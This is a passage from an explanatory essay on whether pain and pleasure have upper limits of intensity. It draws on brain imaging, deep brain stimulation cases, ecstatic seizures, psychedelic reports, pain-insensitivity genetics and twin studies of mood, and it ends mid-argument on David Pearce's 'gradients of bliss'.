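Stronger painful stimuli activate more neurons in the brain and make them fire faster. *Ensemble encoding of nociceptive stimulus intensity* describes work by Apkarian and Shi, who found that the share of responsive neurons in part of a squirrel monkey's thalamus, a relay station for the senses, grew with the intensity of the stimulus. It also cites brain scans of people by Coghill and colleagues, in which activity in many regions on both sides of the brain tracked the intensity of pain. There seems to be no single pain centre whose maximum output would set the maximum pain.

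Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows changes in blood flow, which follow the activity of neurons only indirectly. Researchers can scan volunteers as they rate painful heat, then train a statistical model to predict the ratings from patterns of brain activity. Such a model could reveal pain in someone who can't speak. But it can't show whether people compress the top of the scale, because it learned from their ratings. If volunteers rated two pains of very different intensity as 10, the model would learn to predict 10 for both.

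Rethink Priorities considers gamma oscillations a more promising measure. These are rhythms that arise when groups of neurons fire in sync, usually more than 30 times a second. Some evidence suggests they track differences in pain intensity in people and other mammals. But a stronger rhythm can mean either that more neurons are firing or that the same number are firing more closely in sync, so a rhythm twice as strong doesn't necessarily mean twice as much pain.

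Finding out whether these signals level off would require recording them during the most extreme pains, which experimenters can't ethically inflict. Recording patients during cluster headaches or kidney stones would help. If the signal kept rising after patients had rated their pain a 10, that would suggest that pain can keep increasing past the top of the scale. If the signal stopped rising while patients said the pain was still getting worse, it would be more likely that the measure had saturated than that the pain had.

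### Whether bounded firing means bounded feeling

Neurons have a maximum firing rate, a brain has a finite number of them, and what someone feels depends on what their neurons do. This is a persuasive argument that any particular human brain has a limit on how intense its feelings can be. Such a brain can enter only a limited number of noticeably different states, so one of them must be at least as bad as all the others.

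But this argument doesn't show how bad that state is. Suppose the neurons behind some pain fire once a second when it is barely noticeable and 300 times a second at their limit. How much more intense the pain is at the limit then depends entirely on how its intensity relates to the firing rate.

| Pain grows in proportion to | Strongest pain compared with the mildest |
|---|---|
| The square root of the firing rate | 17 times |
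| The firing rate | 300 times |
| The square of the firing rate | 90,000 times |

The same neurons are compatible with a narrow range of intensity and with one far wider than the hundredfold range that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose. Someone who cites the limits of nerve cells as evidence that pain can't be hundreds of times as intense as a pinprick is assuming, without evidence, a particular rule for how neural activity relates to intensity. People who argue for an enormous range because some neurons fire very fast make the same mistake.

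Epileptic seizures suggest that the intensity of feeling does not depend simply on the total amount of neural firing. During a generalised convulsive seizure, vast numbers of neurons on both sides of the brain fire together, far more than in ordinary life. If total firing determined intensity, these seizures should be among the most intense experiences a person can have, but patients are normally unconscious and remember nothing.

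Patients who lose consciousness during a seizure may feel something terrible and forget it. But in other seizures the abnormal firing stays in one area and the patient remains awake. Someone with a seizure in the part of the cortex that moves the hand may watch the hand jerk and describe it as it happens. They may be frightened, but the firing itself causes neither agony nor joy. In rare patients, seizures in other areas cause ecstasy.

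## Peak experiences from drugs, brain stimulation, seizures and meditation

Ecstatic seizures, electrical brain stimulation, opioids, psychedelic drugs and intensive meditation can all produce states that most people never experience. If any of these states feels better than the best moments of ordinary life, then ordinary life does not reach the upper limit of how good people can feel. To show this, researchers need evidence that people enjoy the state rather than merely crave it, and some way to compare it with more familiar pleasures.

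### Rats that work for electric current

In the mid-1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will repeatedly send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. They do this especially when the electrode is in the lateral hypothalamus, which contains a tract of nerve fibres called the medial forebrain bundle. The rats' persistence shows that they want more current, but not that they like it.

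Researchers also use this set-up to study drugs, by finding the weakest current that a rat will work for and testing whether a drug lowers this threshold. *Heroin and its metabolites* describes a comparison by Hubner and Kornetsky, who found that 6-MAM, a substance the body makes from heroin, was as potent as heroin and about 40 times as potent as morphine. They also sent current into a part of the brain where rats find it unpleasant, and measured how strong it had to be before the rats escaped. In that test, heroin and 6-MAM were only 6.5 times as potent as morphine.

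A drug that is 40 times as potent as another has the same effect at a fortieth of the dose. It doesn't necessarily produce 40 times as much pleasure, and its greatest effect may be no stronger. The gap between 40 and 6.5 shows that we can't work out how rewarding a drug is from how well it relieves distress.

Unlike rats, people can describe what the current feels like. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer treats severe depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle. He says in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, that he has never seen these patients become hypomanic, or abnormally elated and overactive. He says that when he turns the current up too high, the worst they feel is a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. His electrodes may not reach the same fibres as those in the rats, and depressed patients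 may find it harder to feel pleasure. Still, an animal might work hard for a current that doesn't feel like bliss.

### Electrodes in patients

Robert Heath, one of the first to implant electrodes in people, stimulated the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, he and Mickle found that this relieved chronic pain immediately. In 1967, Gol treated six patients in severe pain. One, who had cancer in the spine and hip, felt no pain while the current was on, and the other five felt more comfortable but could still perceive the pain. Schvarcz later reported partial relief in 12 of 19 patients. Weak current relieved pain, while stronger current produced well-being and relaxation.

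These are ordinary feelings, and anyone would feel better if severe pain stopped. A 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus reacted much more dramatically. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that she had the electrode for chronic pain, could control the current herself, and began to use it compulsively because it caused erotic sensations. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she eventually stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to increase the current.

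She clearly felt some pleasure, but much of her behaviour looks like addiction. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues found that her brain used more glucose on both sides during stimulation, while her brain waves stayed the same. Neither result shows how good she felt, and we can't infer from the hours she spent using the stimulator whether the pleasure was stronger than ordinary sexual pleasure.

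There is better evidence of pleasure from a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose case Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and the stimulator needed a new battery. Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives his answers:

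| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. His answers are more informative than a rat's lever presses because he was describing how he felt at that moment and did not have to work for the current. He and Synofzik had agreed on 3 volts, but the next day he asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead, and Synofzik refused.

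The man had been ill for many years, so his 10 might have been no better than a healthy person's very good day. He reached the top of the scale at 4 volts, so he had no higher number to give at 5. He also took part in adjusting the stimulator, so he may have expected stronger current to make him happier. Synofzik could have reduced this problem by changing the voltage in a random order, sometimes to zero, without telling him.

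The neurologist Helen Mayberg took more care not to shape her patient's expectations when she first stimulated a small area of cortex that seems to be overactive in depression. She asked the patient to mention anything she noticed. The patient noticed nothing at the first electrode contact, even at 9 volts or more. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, 6 volts gave her a sudden sense of calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling disappeared when the team switched off the current. Mayberg says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", so even a huge improvement might leave them within the everyday range.

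People's behaviour can also make a feeling seem stronger than their ratings do. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors filmed him while changing his stimulation settings. With stimulation on both sides of the brain, he felt ecstatic, paced the room, grabbed an examiner by the leg and swung his arms as if conducting an orchestra. His score on a mood questionnaire, where lower numbers mean a better mood, fell from 51 to −4. Yet he rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, up from 2 or 3. Excitement isn't the same as pleasure, but anyone watching might have guessed a much higher number.

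Patients who have used strong drugs can compare electrical brain stimulation with a drug high. According to *Rewiring reward in addiction*, Fang and colleagues stimulated the brains of heroin-dependent patients during surgery and reported that this produced intense euphoria similar to that of heroin. The stimulation therefore felt about as good as heroin, but not clearly better.

Published cases also overrepresent strong reactions, because a doctor is more likely to write about a patient who is suddenly overjoyed than about one who feels nothing. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that about two thirds of the contacts on implanted electrodes have no noticeable effect on mood or smiling.

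### Ecstatic seizures

An ecstatic seizure starts with an aura, a period when the patient is conscious and onlookers often notice nothing. Gschwind and Picard (2016), in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, collected 52 published cases. They defined these seizures as causing intense positive emotion, physical well-being and heightened awareness of oneself or the world. One patient said the feeling was certainly more intense than any drug could produce. Another said an orgasm was perhaps the closest thing to it, although the feeling wasn't at all sexual.

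The patients' behaviour suggests that they valued the experience. One woman admitted taking less of her medication to enhance her seizures, and another brought hers on by sitting close to a television. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* also mentions patients who are reluctant to take medication because they want the pleasant sensations. These patients also describe enjoying their seizures, which matters because wanting a seizure doesn't prove that it feels good.

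Gschwind and Picard's summaries of some of the 52 cases mention only a "pleasant feeling" or profound relaxation. The most striking descriptions come from a few people, but other patients may have had similar experiences and not reported them, because they struggled to find the words or feared that doctors would think they were mentally ill. Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei (2021), in *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences*, reduced this underreporting by interviewing all the epilepsy patients treated at two hospitals, in Geneva and Marseille. They found about 20 cases in ten years, and nearly all of these patients described intense positive feelings.

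It is less clear that pleasure makes the experience so remarkable. Picard (2023), in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, concluded from detailed interviews that the aura begins with a feeling of certainty, as if everything were self-evident, and that bliss follows from it. An atheist physicist became a Christian after having such seizures. People who call an aura the best moment of their life may mean that it seemed to reveal the truth, rather than that it felt better than anything else.

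Patients who remember an aura as enormous may also be combining how good it felt with how long it seemed to last. An aura typically lasts less than half a minute, and always less than two or three minutes, but one patient described such moments as having no beginning or end.

A few patients found the feeling too strong. One 25-year-old man described a sense of well-being that kept growing until it became unbearable and he lost consciousness. Synofzik's patient became anxious at 5 volts, although he still called the feeling fantastic. Human pleasure may therefore have a practical limit beyond which it turns into distress. Or the seizure or the current may have spread to neighbouring areas and caused a separate unpleasant feeling, in which case the pleasure itself could have been more intense.

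### Reproducing the state with an electrode

Fabienne Picard and her colleagues suspected that ecstatic auras came from the anterior insula, an area of cortex that helps people sense the state of their own bodies. They tested this on patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that surgeons could find the source of their seizures. In one woman, three seconds of stimulation in the upper part of the anterior insula reproduced her aura, while stimulation elsewhere did not. The team later reproduced auras in two other patients with five seconds of stimulation.

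All three already had ecstatic seizures, which might have changed their brains. They might also have recognised the start of a familiar aura. Nencha, Spinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Insular Stimulation Produces Mental Clarity and Bliss*, addressed both problems by stimulating the insula of a 51-year-old man who had severe epilepsy but had never had an ecstatic seizure. He didn't know when the current was on or how strong it was. At 0.5 to 1.5 milliamps he noticed nothing, at 2 he felt a slight tingling in his trunk, and at 2.5 he felt as if he were falling into a void. At 2.7 to 3 milliamps, he reported a blissful clarity in which he had no limits and everything was connected. This happened repeatedly, and stimulating neighbouring contacts didn't produce the same effect.

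He then completed the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which psychologists had tested on people who had taken psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms.

| Part of the questionnaire | His score | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystical feelings, such as unity and insight | 67 | 75 | 89% |
| Positive mood | 19 | 30 | 63% |
| Loss of the usual sense of time and space | 30 | 30 | 100% |
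| Difficulty of putting it into words | 14 | 15 | 93% |

His total of 130 out of 150 sounds close to a human maximum, but his lowest score was for positive mood, which fits Picard's view that pleasure isn't the core of the state. Nencha and colleagues had also stimulated the same area in five other patients without ecstatic effects, so stimulating it doesn't reliably produce bliss.

*Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation* (Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, 2026) describes three more patients who had never had ecstatic seizures. During stimulation, one felt "as one with the whole universe" and another felt intense serenity and happiness. The third compared the feeling to being with her daughter in a meadow full of flowers on a sunny day, a wonderful moment of a kind that many parents have without brain stimulation. The team found these patients by searching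 past records from several hospitals, so the cases don't show how often the effect occurs.

Brain stimulation can also produce orgasmic pleasure without sexual contact. In *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013) report producing "orgasmic ecstasy" in one patient by stimulating either side of the brain. According to Gschwind and Picard, the stimulation set off bursts of seizure activity that lasted 18 seconds on the left and 45 seconds on the right and spread to the insula. The case does not show that the feeling was better than an ordinary orgasm.

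Picard suggests that ecstasy occurs when a seizure or an electrical current disrupts the insula's usual comparison of the signals the brain expects from the body with those that arrive. She thinks that without any mismatch between the two, the person feels certain and at peace. If she is right, this kind of bliss may have a natural maximum, because a mismatch can't be smaller than zero. Other pleasures might work differently.

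### Psychedelic drugs, MDMA and opioids

*Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* used a version of the Mystical Experience Questionnaire in which people score each item from 1 to 6, where 6 means "extreme, more than any other time in your life". Someone who gives a 6 to an item about positive mood reports a stronger feeling than ever before, but they would give the same score whether it was a tenth stronger than their previous best or a hundred times stronger. Only six of the 30 items are about positive mood, so someone can also get a high total without feeling unusually good.

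Volunteers in psilocybin trials often rank the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. According to Picard, people still considered such experiences spiritually significant more than a year later, so their judgment didn't just reflect how they felt that day. But meaningful experiences need not be pleasant. Many people would count a parent's death among the most meaningful events of their lives, though it could also be among the most painful.

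The effects of expectation are hard to rule out in psychedelic trials. Researchers can give some volunteers a placebo, but a large dose of the drug is hard to mistake for one. Volunteers may also be hoping for a profound experience, and people who fear losing control are less likely to sign up.

In controlled studies of opioids and MDMA, volunteers typically rate how much they like the drug's effects on a visual analogue scale, like those used for pain. These ratings can show that people like the drug more than a placebo, or a large dose more than a small one, but not how much better the drug feels than falling in love. People with a history of drug use may also let their desire for another dose affect their ratings.

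*Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* covers unprompted descriptions of 3,778 experiences with a short-acting psychedelic related to 5-MeO-DMT. Mystical elements, such as a feeling of eternity or of union with ultimate reality, appeared in 31.4% of them, but euphoria in only 2.5%. Some people may not have mentioned that a union with reality felt good. Even so, the descriptions suggest that a drug can transform someone's experience without pleasure being the most noticeable part.

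The largest numbers come from Gómez-Emilsson, who asked people he considered rational and intelligent how intense their experiences with 5-MeO-DMT had been. They usually said that a dose of 10 milligrams or more was at least 100 times as intense as everyday life. He also suggests that LSD might make experience about 1.5 times as intense as normal at 100 micrograms, two or three times at 200, and perhaps ten times at 300. On these figures, intensity grows with roughly the third or fourth power of the dose between 200 and 300 micrograms. Electric shocks, the steepest of the sensations that Stevens's followers measured, have a similar growth rate.

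Gómez-Emilsson accepts that there are many reasons to be sceptical of the claims about 5-MeO-DMT. He chose the respondents, who answered from memory. They were also estimating the intensity and "quantity" of consciousness, not pleasure. A terrifying trip could be as overwhelming as a blissful one, so even a reliable estimate that consciousness increased 100-fold wouldn't show that anyone had felt 100 times as good as usual.

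### Jhana

The jhanas are states of deep absorption that Buddhist meditators reach by concentrating for long periods. Gómez-Emilsson quotes a Buddhist wiki's description of the first jhana, in which goose bumps and other pleasant sensations grow until they explode into ecstasy, and pain in the legs or knees disappears. Buddhists count eight or nine jhanas, and the later ones are calmer and more refined.

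Gómez-Emilsson thinks the later meditative states show what extreme bliss is like, and that it doesn't resemble excitement or sensual pleasure. But meditators might prefer these states because they are more peaceful, even if the pleasure is weaker, much as Freud preferred clear thinking to relief from pain.

The disappearance of pain is easier to interpret, because researchers can control how much pain they cause. They could apply the same painful heat to a meditator's arm before and during jhana and ask for a pain rating each time. If the pain disappeared, they would know that jhana could mask pain of that strength, but not whether strong pleasure was the reason, since intense concentration on something neutral can also make pain less noticeable.

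If meditators can enter jhana when asked, they could rate it while it is happening, repeat it and compare it with familiar pleasures on the same day. That would avoid some of the problems of asking patients about seizures they had years ago. But meditators may train for years to reach a state that their teachers describe as blissful, so they have strong expectations. Those who never reach it may give up and so be missing from the study.

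Brain scans alone couldn't remove these doubts. Activity in the nucleus accumbens during jhana would suggest that the state involves some of the same circuits as other rewards. But the activity could reflect wanting rather than liking, and we couldn't use it to work out how many times better the person felt.

### Putting a number on the best experiences

One patient in the cases Gschwind and Picard collected described an intense pleasure that nothing in reality matched, except perhaps music. People who had never had ecstatic seizures have also reported bliss from a few seconds of electrical brain stimulation. These accounts make it reasonable to believe that some people have felt better than they ever do in everyday life, but the reported size of the difference depends almost entirely on how people are asked about it.

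Dostoevsky had epilepsy and probably based the descriptions of seizures in his novels on his own. In a passage from *The Idiot* that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, Prince Myshkin thinks that a person would happily trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the feeling. Ten years contain about 315 million seconds, so if we treat this as a literal time trade-off and the bliss lasts five seconds, it would have to be about 63 million times as intense as the average moment of the years given up. Parfit's version of the utility monster required a ratio only in the millions.

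Myshkin was trying to convey how wonderful the feeling was, and he didn't actually have to give up ten years of his life. He might also have valued the feeling for its sense of truth or harmony rather than for its pleasure. The people who said that 5-MeO-DMT was 100 times as intense as everyday life may have been speaking just as loosely, even though 100 sounds more like a measurement than 63 million.

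A patient with a stimulator could provide a more trustworthy number, because doctors can switch the same pleasure on and off. Suppose Synofzik's patient had preferred ten minutes at 4 volts to an hour at 3 volts, with the stimulator at a neutral setting for the rest of the hour. If he cared only about how good he felt, the pleasure at 4 volts would have been at least six times as far above neutral as the pleasure at 3. But he would have to choose at the neutral setting, since stimulating the nucleus accumbens might make him want more current without making it feel any better.

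## How much people differ in pain sensitivity and baseline mood

A small change in DNA can alter how someone feels for life. Some people have never felt pain, while others get attacks of burning pain from wearing socks. Healthy people also differ in how much the same heat hurts and in how cheerful they usually are. Almost all of these people have ordinary human brains, so the differences show how far feelings can vary without redesigning the nervous system.

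A biological difference could change a person's baseline (how they feel when nothing much is happening), their sensitivity (how strongly they respond to a given cause), or their maximum (the strongest feeling they can have). Greater sensitivity doesn't imply a wider range, because someone who is very sensitive to heat may reach the same worst pain at a lower temperature.

### People who have never felt pain

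A ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan felt no pain, and he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, traced the condition to the gene SCN9A by studying six children from three families.

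None of the six had ever felt pain anywhere in the body. They could feel touch, tickling and pressure, and could tell hot food from cold. When an examiner squeezed their Achilles tendons, they felt the squeeze but didn't find it unpleasant. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when very young, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The older children had worked out when other people expect pain, and acted hurt after football tackles.

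SCN9A is the gene for Nav1.7, one of the sodium channels that nociceptors use to fire. Heat or pressure causes a small voltage change at the end of the nerve fibre. Nav1.7 then opens and lets in sodium, which amplifies the change until it is large enough to set off an impulse. Cox and colleagues put the normal gene and the families' three mutated versions into cultured cells. The normal channel carried a current more than a hundred times the background level, while the mutated versions carried no more than background.

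McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, found that people without the NaV1.7 channel had no working C-fibre nociceptors, which carry pain signals from the skin. Losing the channel may also reduce pain by making the body's own opioids more active. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, describe evidence that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can partly restore pain in such people. Experiments in mice have given conflicting results about how much this opioid effect matters.

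People born without the ability to feel pain can still feel bad. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* describes five people who lack pain because of mutations in PRDM12, a gene that nociceptors need in order to develop. They had the full normal range of emotions, including painful ones. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman without working Nav1.7, the sodium channel encoded by the gene SCN9A. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily calls pain, so her brain could evidently produce pain all along, though no injury had ever triggered it. SCN9A mutations therefore seem to remove the usual cause of physical pain but not the capacity for bad feelings.

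### Too much of the same channel

Other mutations in SCN9A make Nav1.7 overactive. In inherited erythromelalgia, mild warmth or exercise sets off burning pain in the feet or legs, and cooling them often helps. *The clinical approach to small fibre neuropathy and painful channelopathy* lists wearing socks as one trigger. Paroxysmal extreme pain disorder starts in infancy. In *Paroxysmal extreme pain disorder M1627K mutation in human Nav1.7*, Dib-Hajj, Estacion and colleagues (2008) describe attacks that are triggered by bowel movements and spread to the eyes and jaw as the patient gets older.

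Most erythromelalgia mutations let the channel open after a voltage change 5 to 14 millivolts smaller than usual, so nociceptors respond to weaker stimuli and fire more often. In paroxysmal extreme pain disorder, the channel opens normally but doesn't shut off promptly. The mutation doesn't fully determine how much someone suffers. *Intra- and interfamily phenotypic diversity in pain syndromes* describes three patients who had the same variant but different symptoms.

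Making the channel easier to open doesn't always cause more pain. *Atypical changes in DRG neuron excitability and complex pain phenotype* (Huang, Mis et al., 2018) describes a child whose mutation reduced the voltage change needed to open the channel by 18 millivolts. The child had severe pain attacks almost every day, yet at age ten walked on a broken thigh bone for a full day without complaining. When the researchers put the mutated channel into rat sensory neurons, most fired repeatedly, but 4 out of 46 didn't fire at all. The resting voltage of these four had risen so far that their sodium channels couldn't reset, and all four could fire again once the researchers restored a normal voltage. A nociceptor can therefore fire only within a certain range of resting voltages.

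### Pain that does not bother people

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. They called this pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Six were stroke patients whom Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described in 1988. They recognised painful stimuli as painful but didn't pull away. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and five of them ignored verbal threats.

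Asymbolia suggests that a pain can feel strong without feeling bad. If so, a patient could truthfully rate a pinch as strong when it barely felt bad, and a researcher who asked only about strength would mistake this for intense suffering. But patients who also don't react to threats may have lost something broader, such as their sense of alarm or their concern for their own bodies.

It is also unclear which brain damage causes pain asymbolia. Neurologists have often blamed damage to the insula, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the strokes in Berthier's patients often affected neighbouring areas too, and that nobody has replicated the finding. It also describes a patient with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides who was still emotionally aware of pain. No single small area of the brain seems to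 make pain feel bad.

### Jo Cameron

At 66, Jo Cameron, a woman from Scotland, had a thumb operation that is usually very painful. Her pain score was 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, and the only painkiller she took after surgery was paracetamol. A year before, surgeons had replaced her badly worn hip, which had never hurt. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh, and that very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow".

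Unlike the children in Pakistan, she also had an unusual temperament. She was happy and optimistic, said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She often forgot words mid-sentence.

Habib and colleagues studied a woman who feels little pain and found two genetic differences that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One difference is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA, which removes the start of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. The woman's blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related substances.

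Her relatives provide some evidence that the deletion matters. Her son has the deletion without the common variant and is somewhat insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally. The common variant has a much smaller effect on its own. About a quarter of copies of the gene carry it, so roughly one person in fifteen has two copies of the variant. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of women having surgery for breast cancer, in which those with two copies were less sensitive to cold pain but still felt substantial pain.

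*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explains how the deletion could have this effect. FAAH-OUT doesn't produce a protein, but its activity helps keep FAAH switched on. When the researchers made a similar deletion in one of the two copies in cultured human cells, FAAH activity fell by about half. In Cameron's skin cells, more than a thousand other genes were at least twice as active or at most half as active as in cells from four other women. One of the more active genes was BDNF, which affects mood, but nobody has checked whether the activity of these genes is also altered in her brain.

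One woman differs from four others in many ways, so her cheerfulness may have little to do with FAAH. Her score of zero for depression doesn't show how happy she is either, because the questionnaire covers only symptoms, and an ordinarily contented person can also score zero. If low FAAH activity is enough to cause her condition, drugs that block FAAH should reproduce it. But in a major trial, one such drug didn't relieve pain from knee arthritis, which may mean that the enzyme has to be less active from birth, or that the deletion also works in some other way.

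### The same heat, felt differently

Healthy people also vary widely in pain sensitivity. In *Neural indicators of perceptual variability of pain across species*, 96 volunteers received the same kinds of painful stimulus many times, and their average ratings ranged from 3.1 to 8.1 out of 10. Twin studies suggest that genes explain part of this variation, and that the genes affecting heat pain only partly overlap with those affecting cold pain. A person can therefore be more sensitive to one kind of pain than to another.

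People who give high pain ratings might feel more pain, or might just use the rating scale differently. To investigate this, Coghill, McHaffie and Yen heated the skin on the legs of 17 volunteers to about 49 °C during fMRI scans (*Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain*, 2003). The volunteers who gave higher pain ratings had more activity in parts of the cortex, while the thalamus responded similarly in everyone. In Wake Forest's *Brain imaging confirms that people feel pain differently* (2003), Coghill suggested that much the same signal reaches everyone's brain, and that past experience, emotional state and expectations explain most of the difference in what people feel.

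He and other researchers later failed to reproduce the result. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, scanned 101 people during heat of 48 °C. Their pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10, but three different analyses found no link between people's ratings and their brain activity. The scans could detect the difference between 47 °C and 48 °C in the same person, so they weren't just too crude. The 2003 result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or fMRI may be unsuited to comparing people, since blood flow in the brain differs between them for reasons unrelated to pain.

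Hoeppli and colleagues also grouped the volunteers by low, moderate and high sensitivity. The groups didn't differ in anxiety, depression or the tendency to dwell on pain, which counts against part of Coghill's earlier explanation. The least sensitive group needed a larger rise above 43 °C before their ratings reliably increased. The researchers took this as a sign that the groups really felt the heat differently. But they measured it using the same ratings, so people who rate nearly everything close to zero would produce a similar result.

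*Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (Zhang, Geng and Hu, 2025) used brain recordings from 633 people. How well people could tell pains apart was related to how much their brain activity varied over time. This finding can't show whether people who distinguish pains well also feel worse pain.

### Baseline mood

Researchers usually study differences in mood by asking people how happy or satisfied they are. Twin studies then estimate how much of the variation comes from genes. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If $r_I$ and $r_F$ are the correlations between the scores of identical and fraternal twins, a simple estimate of heritability is

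$$h^2=2(r_I-r_F).$$

With correlations of 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins, heritability is 36%. Meta-analyses of twin studies have estimated the heritability of well-being at about 33% to 40%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, so it doesn't measure how large those differences are. If everyone's feelings became twice as intense, heritability would stay the same.

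Genome-wide studies search the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people for variants that are more common among those with higher well-being. The variants they find have tiny effects, and one might explain about 0.01% of the variation in well-being. If half of all copies of a gene carry that variant, each copy of the variant raises well-being by about 0.014 standard deviations, or 0.03 points on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. No known common variant affects mood as strongly as a broken SCN9A gene affects pain.

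Many small effects could still add up to a large one. If a thousand such genetic variants exist and their effects simply add, someone with every favourable copy would be 14 standard deviations above average, or 28 points on a scale that ends at 10. Feelings might be able to rise that far, but more likely the effects shrink as they accumulate. We can't check, because nobody has ever had such a combination.

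Some people are naturally cheerful, energetic and confident for most of their lives, a temperament that psychiatrists call hyperthymia. They still have bad days, and they seem to differ from other people mainly in their baseline mood. Their happiest moments may be no happier than anyone else's. In mania, mood can rise much higher over days or weeks, but people also become irritable, sleep very little and take serious risks. Their excitement may partly reflect stronger wanting rather than greater pleasure, and doctors have no way of comparing a manic patient's joy with someone else's best day.

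Many people with depression lose interest or pleasure in almost everything, a symptom called anhedonia. This may not lower the maximum pleasure they can feel. In several experiments, depressed people have rated sugar water about as pleasant as other people did, so some of them may still be able to enjoy things and have lost mainly the desire to seek them out. If their pleasure returns when they recover, their brains were still capable of it during the depression.

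### Whether the maximum differs between people

It is hard to tell greater sensitivity from a higher maximum when experiments use only moderate pain. The table uses the normalization formula for a neuron's response to its own input $x$, $R_{\max}\,x/(\sigma+x)$, as a rough model of pain. The typical person has a maximum ($R_{\max}$) of 100 and a $\sigma$ of 100. The sensitive person has the same maximum but a $\sigma$ of 10, and the last person has a maximum of 200.

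| Strength of stimulus | Typical person | More sensitive, same maximum | Same $\sigma$, double the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 18 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 99 | 182 |

At a strength of 100, the two unusual people feel almost the same pain. The weakest stimulus shows that one of them is more sensitive, but showing that the other has a higher maximum requires the strongest stimulus, which experimenters can't ethically use. Hoeppli and colleagues found that the sensitive group's ratings began to flatten at 48 to 49 °C, which is consistent with the middle column. But ratings would also flatten if people reached the top of the rating scale while their pain was still increasing.

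Erythromelalgia is the most likely of these conditions to raise the maximum intensity of pain, because the mutations make nociceptors fire more often as well as respond to weaker stimuli. But the spinal cord and brain may still limit pain to the same maximum as in other people. Patients who have also had kidney stones or given birth could compare those pains with their attacks, as people with cluster headaches have done. If most said that an attack caused by wearing socks was much worse than a kidney stone, sensitivity to warmth alone couldn't explain it, though their kidney stones might have been mild.

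### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that biotechnology should abolish suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposed redesigning humans and other animals so that they feel only varying degrees of well-being, which he calls "gradients of bliss". He points to people with naturally high moods as evidence that a high baseline is compatible with a normal life. In his view, feelings can guide behaviour without being bad, as long as some options feel better than others.

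Suppose that a person's feelings run from −10 to +10. Adding 12 to each would give a range from +2 to +22, with every difference the same size as before. But that requires feelings more than twice as good as the person's current best. If +10 is the limit, we could instead squeeze everything into the range from +2 to +10:

$$v' = 6+0.4v$$

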